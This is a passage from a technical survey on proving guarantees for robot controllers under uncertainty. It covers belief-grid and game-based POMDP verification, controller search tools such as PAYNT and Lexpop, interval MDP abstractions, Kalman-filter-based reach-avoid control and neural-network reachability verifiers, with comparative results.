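When certainty is impossible, a verifier has to work with the probabilities themselves. *Verification and control of partially observable probabilistic systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2017) extends the model checker PRISM to do this by laying a grid over the space of beliefs. At resolution $M$, the grid contains every belief whose probabilities are all multiples of $1/M$. A robot that could be in any of four cells has 35 such beliefs at resolution 4. With 49 cells, there are 270,725 at resolution 4 and about 52 billion at resolution 10.

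PRISM computes a value for each grid point. When an action leads to a belief between grid points, it takes a weighted average of the values at nearby points. This average may overestimate the true value but never underestimates it, because averaging amounts to telling the robot which of those grid points is the true one. The result is an upper bound on the best achievable probability of success. PRISM then derives a controller from these values and computes that controller's exact probability of success, which is a lower bound. If the aim is to minimise a cost, the first result is the lower bound and the second is the upper bound.

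In one of Norman and colleagues' examples, a robot starts at a random place in a maze with 14 locations, can see only the walls next to it, and has to reach a target in the fewest moves on average.

| Resolution | Grid points | Lower bound (moves) | Upper bound (moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 4.38 | infinite |
| 3 | 74 | 4.87 | 5.31 |
| 4 | 150 | 4.88 | 5.31 |
| 5 | 283 | 5.07 | 5.31 |
| 6 | 501 | 5.31 | 5.31 |

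At resolution 2, the controller sometimes never reaches the target, so its expected number of moves is infinite. PRISM found the best controller at resolution 3, and the later work only proved that no other controller does better. Nobody can say in advance how fine the grid must be, and a slightly finer grid can give worse bounds. The amount of computation also grows quickly. A wireless scheduling problem with 6,825 states, in which only the condition of three channels was hidden, took 1.4 million grid points and 24 minutes, and its bounds were still 2.00 and 2.34 lost packets.

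The model checker Storm explores only beliefs that the robot can reach from its starting belief. There are often infinitely many, so Storm stops at some point and assumes that from there on the robot follows a simple fallback controller. If this controller succeeds from state $s$ with probability $p(s)$, then a belief $b$ at the edge of the explored region gets the value

$$\underline{V}(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,p(s).$$

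A real robot could switch controllers this way, so the method gives a lower bound on the best achievable probability. The tightness of the bound depends on the fallback controller.

Chakraborty and colleagues found cases in which this bound was useless. Their robot moves on a square grid in which 10% of the cells are holes. Its moves fail with probability 0.1, it cannot tell one safe cell from another, and it has to avoid the holes forever. On grids from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20, Storm explored 3 to 18 million beliefs in about four to six minutes. It returned a lower bound of 0 every time because its fallback controllers could not guarantee safety. Yet on 19 of the 20 grids, a controller with no memory stays safe with probability above 0.5.

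### Letting an opponent choose the hidden state

Another approach, from *Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions* (Winterer, Junges and colleagues, 2017), avoids beliefs altogether by merging all states that give the robot the same observation. Whenever the robot acts, an imaginary opponent chooses which of the merged states is the real one. This turns the POMDP into a game in which both players see everything, and model checkers can solve such games efficiently. The opponent can do anything chance could do and more, so the robot's probability of winning the game is a lower bound on its probability of success in the POMDP.

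In their test case, a robot crosses a room while a vacuum cleaner moves around at random. The robot always knows its own position but sees the cleaner only within three cells. On a 5 × 6 grid, PRISM's belief-grid method took 70 minutes, while solving the game took half a second. On a 6 × 6 grid, PRISM ran out of memory. The team solved the game on grids of up to 50 × 50, where it had 1.4 million states and took a little over an hour, and proved that the robot crosses safely with a probability of at least 0.992.

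The opponent can also be unrealistically strong. In a corridor 4 cells wide and 100 long, the guaranteed probability fell to 0.83, because the opponent could make the cleaner reappear in front of the robot after the robot had passed it. Letting the robot remember whether it had last seen the cleaner ahead or behind raised the guarantee to 0.97 for every length tested. The abstraction also made the robot behave oddly, sometimes driving towards the cleaner to keep it in view, because the opponent gains power only when the cleaner is out of sight.

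The method works well here because the only hidden information is the position of a distant obstacle. It would do much worse for a robot that is unsure of its own position, because the opponent could then move the robot between places that look alike.

### Searching for controllers instead of beliefs

Since a finite-state controller is easy to check, a program can also search through controllers directly. The number of controllers grows even faster than the number of beliefs on a grid. With four actions and six observations, there are 4,096 deterministic controllers without memory, 69 billion with two memory states and about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ with three.

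The tool PAYNT handles such numbers by checking whole families of controllers at once. It builds an MDP in which the robot may switch between members of the family at every step. The best value in this MDP is at least as good as that of any single member. If this value does not beat the best controller found so far, PAYNT discards the family. Otherwise it splits the family and continues. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) describes a small example with about 20 billion candidates, for which PAYNT needed only 545 model-checking runs. It found the best controller after 105 runs and used the rest to prove that no other controller with three memory states is better. Such a proof does not cover larger controllers.

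Andriushchenko and colleagues combined PAYNT with Storm's belief exploration in a tool named SAYNT. Storm uses PAYNT's controllers as fallbacks, and PAYNT uses Storm's results to select actions worth trying. They demonstrated the benefit on an artificial model with 2,741 states, where the task was to reach a target in as few steps as possible. Within 15 minutes, Storm alone found a controller that took 18,870 steps on average, and PAYNT alone found one that took 8,223. With PAYNT's controller as its fallback, Storm found one that took 6,471. Alternating between the two tools reduced the average to 4,805, which is optimal because it matches a separately computed lower bound.

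### Learning a controller and then checking it

In 2026 two groups published methods that take candidates from programs that offer no guarantee and verify them with a model checker. CPLUS, by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses the planner DESPOT, which simulates possible futures to choose an action. CPLUS queries DESPOT for its actions after various histories and builds a small finite-state controller that matches them. The model checker Storm then computes the controller's exact probability of staying safe. If this probability is too low, Storm returns a set of paths that end in failure. CPLUS searches these paths for a point where the controller and DESPOT choose different actions, makes further queries there and builds a larger controller.

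In the 12-cell example, the robot must stay on the grid and avoid bad cells with a probability above 0.7. The first controller always moves right. Storm returns a counterexample in which four successful moves take the robot off the grid, with a probability of about 0.66. The second controller has four memory states. It moves right three times and then alternates between two safe cells, which keeps the robot safe with probability 0.729.

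CPLUS may run forever or stop without finding a controller, but every controller it returns comes with a proof. In a comparison with Storm and PAYNT with a ten-minute limit, the results depended heavily on the problem.

| Model | States | Storm | PAYNT | CPLUS with DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze with unreliable moves | 15 | 232 s | 0.01 s | 8 s |
| Hallway, longer version | 24 | 0.01 s | no result | 69 s |
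| Hallway, 50 moves and a turn | 154 | 1 s | no result | 139 s |
| Guess the duplicate card | 356 | 93 s | no result | no result |
| 20 × 20 grid with holes | about 400 | bound of 0 | 4 of 5 grids, 0.01 s | 0 of 5 grids |

The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Storm explored 17 million beliefs in the 15-state maze, whereas three were enough for the 24-state hallway. PAYNT is very fast when a tiny controller is enough, but it fails when the controller has to count. CPLUS can produce larger controllers, such as one with 53 memory states for the 50-move hallway, but it slows down as the number of observations grows. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that engineers should run several such tools side by side.

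*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest models so far. Its method, Lexpop, first trains a neural network with memory in a fast simulation of the model. Because this memory consists of real numbers, no model checker can compute the network's exact probability of success. Lexpop therefore records the network's behaviour, fits a finite-state controller to the recordings and verifies that controller with Storm.

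The team tested Lexpop on seven models with up to 520,000 states and gave SAYNT 30 minutes for each. Lexpop's training took about 23 minutes and the extraction another 2 to 8, on a laptop processor. On the largest model, in which a drone has to reach a target, Lexpop's controller had a verified success probability of 0.58, against 0.40 for SAYNT's. On another model, with 130,000 states, the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.80. SAYNT hardly improved on the memoryless controller it started with on the big models. It did better than Lexpop on a rock-sampling problem with 11,000 states, and the two were about equal on a small maze.

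Lexpop's controllers needed little memory, often only three states. One reason may be that they can choose actions at random, which can replace memory. In the corridor without a sensor, a memoryless controller that turns left with probability 0.003 at each step and otherwise moves right delivers with probability 0.99. But it takes about 330 steps on average, whereas the counting controller needs six.

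Storm's figure of 0.58 is exact for the drone's controller in the model, but it doesn't show how much better another controller could do. An engineer needs an upper bound for that, and only crude bounds are easy to compute for models of this size. One example is the success probability of a robot that can see everything.

### One controller for many models

All these proofs assume that the engineer's model is correct. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single model with a finite set of models that includes the true one. The models might differ in where an obstacle stands or how often the wheels slip. A controller's robust value is its worst result on any model in the set, so it does at least that well on the true model.

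The rfPG algorithm alternates between using PAYNT to find the model on which the current controller does worst and adjusting the controller to do better on that model. PAYNT uses what the models have in common to avoid checking them one at a time. In Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025), Galesloot writes that the method can handle more than 100,000 models. In one example, rfPG found a nearly optimal controller with just two memory states for a robot that must get around a rock without knowing where it is.

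rfPG scales well with the number of models but not with their size, because each adjustment involves a calculation over every state. Hudák and colleagues compared it with a version of Lexpop that trains on the worst models found so far. On a rover problem with 86 states and 6,000 models, rfPG was slightly better. On a drone problem with 44,000 states and 3,200 models, rfPG's controllers had a typical worst-case success probability of 0.01, compared with 0.59 for Lexpop's. The team had to restrict rfPG to controllers without memory on the drone problem because it could not otherwise finish even one round.

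Robust controllers are also harder to extract from a neural network. In one obstacle-avoidance problem, the gap between the network and the extracted controller widened as training continued. Removing the limit on the number of memory states closed the gap, so the limit had caused it. The network had apparently learned to identify which model it was in, and a few memory states could not store that information.

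### Planners without a proof

Most robots that plan with POMDPs use sampling-based planners instead. These focus on beliefs the robot is likely to encounter and accept a good plan rather than the best one. Kurniawati describes how quickly they improved. Around 2000, most test problems had fewer than 30 states, and the best algorithms needed hours. The planner PBVI then solved a target-finding problem with 870 states in about 50 hours. Its successor HSVI2 found a better plan in two hours, and SARSOP found an even better one in six seconds. SARSOP has also handled a rock-sampling problem with more than 100,000 states.

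Planners such as POMCP and DESPOT handle larger models by planning while the robot operates. POMCP represents the current belief as a collection of sampled states. It simulates many futures from these states, favouring actions that have turned out well or that it has rarely tried, and then executes the action with the best average result. Because it needs only a simulator, not a list of states and probabilities, it can plan in very large and even continuous state spaces.

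Some of these planners, such as HSVI2 and SARSOP, do maintain an upper and a lower bound on the value of the best plan, but on realistic problems users usually stop them long before the two meet. The bounds also apply to a discounted reward, in which later events count for less. With DESPOT's default discount factor of 0.95, a collision 100 steps ahead has only 0.6% of the weight of an immediate one, so a plan can score well despite a substantial risk of a late collision. Researchers have extended HSVI to undiscounted probabilities of reaching a goal, but Hudák and colleagues could not get the software to handle their large models, about 100 times bigger than those in the original tests.

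CPLUS checks a planner's decisions before the robot uses them. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) instead builds the guarantee into the planner by modifying POMCP's rewards so that the search favours plans whose success it can verify from the belief. The method works for any formula in linear temporal logic. Because the general problem is undecidable, it can miss a good plan, but it does not overstate the probability that a plan succeeds.

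### Most test problems are still grids

Five of the seven models in Hudák and colleagues' main comparison are grids or mazes, and the other two describe a communication network. Apart from card games, Chakraborty and colleagues used only grids, mazes and hallways. Wang and colleagues tried their planner on a physical robot, but the planner requires a discrete map of the workspace.

These grids leave out momentum and most other physical detail, and there is little room to add it. Adding one hidden obstacle that could be in any of 400 places increases the model of a robot on a floor from 8,000 cells to 3.2 million states. That is six times as many states as in Lexpop's largest model, and it still doesn't include the robot's speed. The results for rfPG all come from simulations with discrete states. Galesloot expects such controllers to be useful for high-level decisions, but writes that real-world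 use will require methods for continuous spaces.

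## How can continuous motion be reduced to a finite model without losing the guarantee?

When a robot's motion is noisy, its chance of reaching the next cell depends on its exact position within the current cell, which a finite model doesn't record.

Suppose an engineer divides a corridor into cells 0.5 m long. A command moves the robot 0.5 m to the right, with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.1 m. From the centre of its cell, the robot lands in the next cell with probability 0.988. From either edge, the probability is only 0.5, because the command aims the robot at a boundary of the next cell and half of all errors put it on the wrong side.

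An ordinary MDP would use a single number, such as the 0.988 for the centre, and account for the resulting error separately. Wooding and Lavaei (2024), in *IMPaCT*, give a standard bound on the difference between the probability of success in the model and in the real system:

$$\left|P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{model}}\right| \le K \cdot H \cdot L \cdot \eta$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps, $\eta$ the cell size, $L$ the volume of the state space, and $H$ a limit on how quickly the transition probabilities change with position. If $H L \eta$ is 0.001, the error is at most 0.1 after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

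### Interval MDPs

An interval MDP stores a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. In the corridor, the probability of landing in the next cell lies between 0.5 and 0.988. The probabilities of staying in the same cell and of overshooting by one cell each lie between 0 and 0.5. The model is sound if, for every point in a cell and every command, the true probabilities of reaching the other cells fall within the intervals. This condition is the probabilistic counterpart of the one Reissig and colleagues set for transitions.

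The controller then has to do as well as possible whatever the true probabilities are. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a game in which the controller chooses an action and an opponent called nature chooses the worst probabilities that the model permits. For a reach-avoid property, goal cells have the value 1 and unsafe cells the value 0. All other cells start at 0, and robust value iteration updates them repeatedly:

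$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{p \in \Delta(s,a)}\; \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_k(s')$$

The set $\Delta(s,a)$ contains every probability distribution whose values lie within the intervals for action $a$ in cell $s$. After $k$ rounds, $V_k(s)$ is a lower bound on the probability that the best policy succeeds within $k$ steps.

Nature's choice is an optimisation problem that a program can solve by sorting the successors from lowest to highest value. The program first gives every successor its lower bound. It then assigns the remaining probability in sorted order, moving on whenever a successor reaches its upper bound. Suppose a robot can drive to its goal quickly or slowly, and may end up at the goal, in a neighbouring cell with a current value of 0.5, or in an obstacle.

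| | Goal (value 1) | Neighbouring cell (value 0.5) | Obstacle (value 0) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: intervals | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.2 | |
| Fast: nature's choice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Slow: intervals | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.02 | |
| Slow: nature's choice | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

For the fast action, the lower bounds add up to 0.7, which leaves a probability of 0.3 to assign. In the worst case, 0.2 of this goes to the obstacle and 0.1 to the neighbouring cell, so the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70. The slow action guarantees 0.74, so the controller chooses it, although the fast one could achieve 0.95 under the most favourable probabilities.

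If there is no time limit, the program also needs a safe stopping rule. A robot that succeeds with probability 0.001 per attempt and can try forever will eventually succeed with probability 1. The iteration raises its value from 0 to 0.001 in the first round, so a program that stops when the change is below 0.002 reports almost no chance of success. Wooding and Lavaei's tool therefore runs a second iteration that starts at 1 and stops when the two results are close. They note that the bounds on the probability of staying safe forever are often trivial, either 0 and 1 or both 0. The second case makes sense with Gaussian noise, because a robot in a bounded region has some chance of leaving it at every step and so will eventually leave.

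### Aiming at the same point from everywhere in a cell

The intervals in the corridor are wide because the robot carries out the same command wherever it is in the cell. If the controller can read the exact position, it can instead command the move that would take the robot to the centre of the next cell, which is between 0.25 and 0.75 m depending on where the robot starts. The probability of landing in the next cell is then 0.988 from every starting point, so the interval shrinks to a single number.

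In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) give each action in their finite model a target set. An action is available in a cell only if the robot could reach the action's target set from every point of that cell if there were no noise. While the robot operates, the software solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the command that leads from the current position to the target set.

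Their method also covers robots whose physical parameters are uncertain. In one example, a drone's mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Ignoring drag, a force of 5 N applied for one second changes a 1 kg drone's speed by 5 m/s and a 0.75 kg drone's by 6.7 m/s. The mass has no known probability distribution, so the method considers every possible value and replaces the drone's single predicted end point with a box that contains all the possible end points.

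The drone had to reach a position of at least 8 within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. The team divided position and speed into 24 × 20 cells, and the whole computation took about three seconds. For comparison, they built a second model that assumed a mass of 1 kg. At the extreme masses, for 6% of the starting states, the controllers from this second model had a lower simulated probability of success than the model had guaranteed. This never happened with the method that allowed for the uncertain mass.

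Such a guarantee can be too cautious because the interval MDP lets the uncertain probabilities vary independently for each cell and action. It therefore includes a drone that is heavy at one step and light at the next. Suilen and colleagues call models with this independence "rectangular". A more accurate model would link the probabilities, but general links between states make the worst case much harder to compute.

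### Intervals from data

Badings and colleagues do not assume that the engineer knows the distribution of the noise either. They draw $N$ samples of it, for instance from wind measurements, and compute the box of possible end points for each sample. For each cell, the software counts the boxes that lie completely inside it and the boxes that at least touch it. The first count leads to a lower bound on the transition probability, the second to an upper bound. If $\tilde R$ boxes touch the cell, the upper bound is

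$$\bar p = \frac{\tilde R}{N} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}},$$

where $\beta$ is the accepted risk that this bound is wrong. The square root is a safety margin for bad luck in the sampling.

The risks of error for all the intervals add up, so each risk must be tiny. With 480 cells and, say, 480 actions, the model has up to 230,400 different intervals with two bounds each. For 99% confidence in all of them, $\beta$ must be about 2 × 10⁻⁸. With the drone's 20,000 samples, the margin is then 0.021. Confidence of 99.9999% would raise the margin only to 0.026, but halving it would take four times as many samples. The final guarantee is 99% confidence that the robot succeeds with at least the computed probability.

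This approach requires linear equations for the robot's motion. Jiang, Zhao and Coogan (2022), in *Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction*, allow part of the motion to be unknown and learn it with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that estimates a function from samples, along with the error in that estimate. Their algorithm uses the current model to find paths that avoid violating the specification, collects data along those paths and builds a model with narrower intervals. They demonstrated it on a navigation task for a mobile robot.

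Nazeri and colleagues go further and assume only a limit on how strongly the next state can depend on the present one. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* that some of the resulting intervals have a lower bound of zero. Suppose a robot keeps trying to pass through a door. If each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the robot eventually gets through with probability 1. If the interval is 0 to 0.1, the probability could be 0 on every attempt, so the guaranteed probability of getting through is 0.

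Bahmani and colleagues call a model stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero on its probability. They prove that a verifier can check any temporal-logic formula on a stable model with the same kinds of automata that work for ordinary MDPs. Other models require automata that also work in games against an opponent, and these are harder to construct. This gives an engineer who wants to prove that a robot keeps returning to two offices a reason to collect enough data to raise the lower bounds above zero.

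### Tighter models and faster computers

Even correct probability intervals allow behaviour that the robot cannot produce. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six cells and a noise term divided into five equally likely ranges. For each range, the paper computes the set of places the system can reach from the first cell. Each set overlaps more than one cell, so no range guarantees a particular successor, and the lower bound on the probability of reaching each cell is 0. The intervals then allow cells 5 and 6 to both have probability 0. In the real system, their combined probability is at least 0.2, because noise from the fifth range occurs with probability 0.2 and always leads to one of them.

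Their remedy is to let nature choose only after chance has selected a range:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{c} P(c) \min_{s' \in S(s,a,c)} V_k(s')$$

$P(c)$ is the probability of noise range $c$, and $S(s,a,c)$ is the set of cells the system can reach from $s$ under action $a$ with noise from that range. If cells 5 and 6 are the goal and the other cells have value 0, the interval MDP guarantees a probability of 0 of reaching the goal in this step, while the new model guarantees 0.2. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and noise ranges, their model never gives a weaker guarantee than the interval MDP. Their model also needs no optimisation for nature's move, because a program only has to find the lowest value in each set. The method applies to nonlinear motion and non-Gaussian noise, as long as the controller can read the state.

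A better model does not reduce the number of cells, so other researchers have turned to larger computers. Wooding and Lavaei's tool IMPaCT constructs the interval MDP and searches for a controller in parallel on many processors, including graphics cards. This works well because the computations for different cells are largely independent.

In one of their smaller examples, a robot moves on a square of 20 × 20 units. They divide the square in steps of 0.5, and the robot's two commands and an external disturbance in steps of 0.1. This gives about 1,600 cells, 400 commands and 10 disturbance values, so a full table of lower bounds has about 10 billion entries, and the upper bounds need a second table. They used a machine with 128 processor cores and 2 TB of memory.

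Their largest example has 14 dimensions, the same number as a seven-joint arm. With three intervals per variable, a full table for such a system would have 23 trillion entries for each command, too many for that machine. The example shows how large a system the software can handle, but such a coarse model of an arm could hardly distinguish a raised elbow from a lowered one.

Another way to deal with many dimensions is to split the system. Badings and colleagues verified a temperature controller for a five-room building with ten state variables, which are the temperatures of the rooms and radiators. They modelled each room separately and treated the influence of its neighbours as an unknown disturbance, limited by the largest temperature difference the specification allows. This works when the parts affect each other only weakly, but the joints of a robot arm affect each other strongly when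 the arm moves fast.

### Hidden state and the Kalman filter

All the methods so far let the controller read the state. A controller that receives only noisy measurements has to act on a belief, and a belief about a continuous state could have any shape. But the belief stays Gaussian if it starts Gaussian, the motion is linear with Gaussian noise, and each measurement is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise. The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm in robotics, then computes the belief's mean and its covariance, which describes the spread.

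For a robot on a line that receives readings of its position, the spread is a single variance $P$. If $Q$ is the variance of the motion noise and $R$ that of the sensor noise, one step of the filter is

$$P^- = P + Q, \qquad K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)\,P^-.$$

The move adds uncertainty, and the reading then removes some of it. The gain $K$ also determines how far the mean shifts towards the reading. The variance formulas include neither the reading nor the command, so an engineer can compute the whole sequence of variances before the robot moves. With a motion error of 0.1 m, a sensor error of 0.2 m and an initial uncertainty of 0.5 m (all standard deviations), the uncertainty falls to 0.19 m after one reading and 0.15 m after two, then settles at 0.125 m.

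Only the mean remains unpredictable, and it has no more dimensions than the state, so a finite model can track the mean as if it were the position of a fully visible robot. In this example, once the filter has settled, the mean moves as commanded with a random error of 0.1 m per step. That is the same error as in the corridor above, so a controller that aims the mean at the centre of the next cell succeeds with probability 0.988.

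The obstacles, however, affect the real robot, which may be some distance from the mean. Thom Badings and colleagues deal with this in *Correct-by-construction reach-avoid control of partially observable linear stochastic systems* (2021). They choose a probability $\beta$, compute a radius around the mean within which the true state lies with at least that probability, and enlarge the obstacles by that radius. The goal region has to shrink for the same reason. For $\beta = 0.999$ and the settled filter, the radius is 0.41 m. Enlarging both sides of a 0.8 m doorway by that much closes it, even for a robot with no width. With a sensor accurate to 0.05 m, the radius would be 0.15 m.

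The bound has to hold at every step, and the filter's errors at successive steps are correlated, because each estimate builds on the previous one. The paper's current version, from 2023, therefore uses Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. Over $N$ steps the guarantee becomes

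$$P_{\text{real}} \ge P_{\text{model}} - (N+1)(1-\beta).$$

If the finite model guarantees a success probability of 0.95 over 20 steps and $\beta$ is 0.999, the real robot succeeds with probability at least 0.929. By Boole's inequality, the chance that all 21 estimates are within the bound is at least 0.979. Assuming independent errors would raise this only to 0.9792. Over 1,000 steps, the same $\beta$ would leave no guarantee at all. Raising it to 0.99999 limits the reduction in the guaranteed probability to about 0.01 and increases the distance from 0.41 to 0.55 m.

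The computation needed to build the finite model is harder to avoid. The first version of the paper included a test of a robot on a line, with position and speed as its state variables. Refining the partition from 21 × 21 to 41 × 41 cells raised the number of transitions from about 304,000 to 15.6 million, and the run time from 9 to 165 seconds. The number of transitions grew by a factor of 51, although the number of cells grew less than fourfold. One likely reason is that finer cells also bring more target sets and more possible successors for each action. If the numbers of target sets and successors both grow in proportion to the number of cells, the number of transitions rises about 55-fold. The current version of the paper no longer contains this test. Its largest systems have six dimensions, half as many as a quadrotor.

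### Observers and simulation relations

Enlarging the unsafe region to allow for estimation error is an older idea. Lesser and Abate built an observer, a program that estimates the state from measurements, whose estimate stays within a bounded distance of the true state. They treated the observer as a fully visible model of the system and synthesised a controller for it, using a safe region adjusted by that bound. Their guarantee covers the probability of remaining safe for a limited number of steps.

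Haesaert, Abate and Van den Hof used a more general tool, an approximate simulation relation, which pairs states of a simple model with states of the real system. The outputs of paired states may differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For every action in the simple model, there must be a command that keeps the two systems paired after the next step. A controller for the simple model then works for the real system, with an output error of at most $\varepsilon$. In versions for random systems, the pairing may fail with a small probability $\delta$ at each step. The engineer subtracts this probability from the guarantee, as with the filter's error probability.

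The simple model can have fewer variables than the original, or replace the hidden state with an estimate, instead of dividing the space into a grid. *Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2015) uses such models to design controllers for linear systems with noisy motion and sensors. Haesaert and colleagues also tried their controller on the climate control of a building with few sensors, a physical system that changes much more slowly than a robot.

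In 2018 Haesaert and other colleagues extended the idea to POMDPs in *Temporal Logic Control of POMDPs via Label-based Stochastic Simulation Relations*. They pair the robot's belief with a state of a finite model and compare the two by the facts the specification depends on, such as whether the robot has reached its goal. This gives a lower bound on the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula.

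### Specifications about the belief itself

An engineer may want the robot to know where it is before it acts. An ordinary temporal-logic formula cannot express this, because it refers only to the true state. In *Control in Belief Space with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), Vasile, Leahy, Belta and colleagues introduced Gaussian distribution temporal logic, whose formulas refer to the mean and covariance of a Gaussian belief. A formula can require the robot to go to a region and reduce the variance of its position estimate below 0.1 m² (a standard deviation of about 0.32 m).

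One planner picks sample points instead of dividing the belief space into cells. Each point has a local feedback controller that keeps the robot nearby until the belief's mean and covariance have settled close to known values. The robot then leaves each point with nearly the same belief, however it got there, so the planner can ignore its earlier history. The points and the routes between them form a finite graph. The planner combines this graph with an automaton for the formula to get an MDP, then computes the best policy with standard methods.

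The team tested the approach on a physical ground robot, using a network of external cameras to locate it, so the measurement errors were real. Few of the methods in this section have been tested under such conditions. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the planner estimates the probabilities of the routes by simulation instead of bounding them, and it considers only the points it has sampled, so it may miss a better plan. The robot must also wait at a point for its position estimate to settle, which takes time and is impossible for a robot that cannot stop, such as a fixed-wing aircraft.

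### What nonlinear motion and other beliefs break

Nonlinear motion can be reduced to a finite model. Gracia and Lahijanian's method covers it, and the robot in Wooding and Lavaei's example is nonlinear. The reduction becomes difficult when the state is also hidden, because the Kalman filter is then no longer exact.

Suppose a robot drives 10 m in a straight line, but its initial heading is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians (17 degrees). Its possible final positions lie on an arc 10 m from the start, but their mean is 9.56 m from the start, where the robot cannot be. Engineers often estimate position with an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the nonlinear motion model with a linear approximation at each step. This works well in many robots, but it provides no proven bound on the distance between the estimate and the true state, so engineers cannot use it to calculate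 how much to enlarge obstacles to guarantee safety.

Ambiguous readings cause more serious problems. In the corridor with doors at cells 1 and 3, the first "door" reading gives each of those cells a probability of 0.41. The mean of this belief is 2.2, close to cell 2, but the probability that the robot is in cell 2 is only 0.09. An obstacle enlarged to cover both likely positions would block most of the corridor. Describing a belief with several peaks takes several Gaussians or a large set of sampled states, and either adds many dimensions to the finite model.

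The covariance also stops being predictable if the sensor's accuracy varies by location. A camera may locate the robot precisely near a landmark and poorly in an empty hallway, so the uncertainty depends on the route. The finite model must then track the covariance as well as the mean. If a robot on a floor has three state variables, the covariance adds six more numbers. With 20 intervals for each of these nine quantities, the grid grows from 8,000 cells to 512 billion.

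## What can be proved about continuous motion without a finite model?

A grid that covers the beliefs of a robot on a floor can need 512 billion cells. Other methods avoid most of this computation by using bounds or inequalities that hold at every point in a whole region of the state space. They can often handle more state variables than a grid can, but they usually prove simpler properties, such as that the robot stays clear of obstacles or reaches a goal by a fixed time.

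### Enclosing every state the robot can reach

Set propagation starts with a set that contains every possible starting state. The software computes a second set that contains every state the robot could be in one time step later, and repeats this up to a time limit. The true reachable set rarely has a simple shape, so the software encloses it in an over-approximation, such as a box. If no box touches an obstacle, the robot cannot hit one in the model. If a box touches an obstacle, the robot may still be safe, because the box can include states the robot never reaches.

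If the controller is a neural network, a proof must also bound every command the network could give. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe the standard technique in *Closing the Loop*, which is to bound each neuron's output between two straight lines. A common type of neuron outputs its input $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If $z$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the output is never below 0 and never above $(z+1)/2$. Chaining such bounds through the layers gives an upper and a lower bound on the command, both linear in the robot's state. The bounds on each neuron are slightly loose, since at $z = 0$ they allow any output up to 0.5 when the true output is 0.

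Much larger errors arise when the software does not track how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a robot starts within 1 m of a line and corrects half of its distance from the line at each step. After ten steps it is within 1 mm of the line. Software that encloses the position and the correction separately also includes the impossible case in which a robot 1 m to the left of the line moves another 0.5 m to the left. Its enclosure grows by half at each step and extends 58 m to either side of the line after ten steps.

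An enclosure can also grow because of its shape. The state of a frictionless pendulum, plotted as angle against suitably scaled speed, moves in a circle. If a square of states turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around it is 41% wider. Turning and enclosing the square ten times makes the enclosure 32 times as wide, although the true set has not grown.

More flexible shapes and formulas that preserve the dependencies reduce both kinds of growth. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes a related choice between bounding one step at a time and joining copies of the whole loop for all time steps to bound them together. The second method can give tighter results but takes more computation.

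If the bounds are still too loose, the program can split the problem by dividing the starting set or by treating a neuron's positive and negative inputs as separate cases. Each part is easier to bound, but the number of parts can grow exponentially. Dividing the range of each of four state variables into eight pieces produces 4,096 starting sets. CLIPPER, an algorithm by Akinwande and colleagues, computes the bounds on the robot's motion and on its neurons together. It can then split whichever is making the bounds too loose, and a graphics processor can work on many parts in parallel.

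A program can also compute backwards from the unsafe region, enclosing all the states that could lead into it. The robot is safe if no starting state lies in that enclosure. To prove that the robot reaches its goal, the program needs an under-approximation, a set that contains only states certain to reach the goal. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute both kinds of set for nonlinear systems and combine them with forward propagation. The combined algorithm clearly outperformed earlier tools on their benchmarks.

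### What current verifiers can handle

An annual competition compares verifiers for neural-network controllers on shared problems. The 2026 edition had four tools and twelve benchmarks, none with more than twelve state variables. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives these results for CORA, one of the four tools.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result | Computing time |
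|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor climbs to a given height and stays there | 12 | 5 s | proved | 33 s |
| Aircraft keeps its course and orientation within limits | 12 | 2 s | counterexample | 7 s |
| Rotating body avoids an unsafe region | 6 | 3 s | proved | 5 s |
| Robot passes an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | proved | 412 s |
| Robot passes an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 6 s | proved | 2 s |
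| Cart balances a pole, reduced starting set | 4 | 10 s | proved | 227 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 4 | 40 s | no answer | 95 s |

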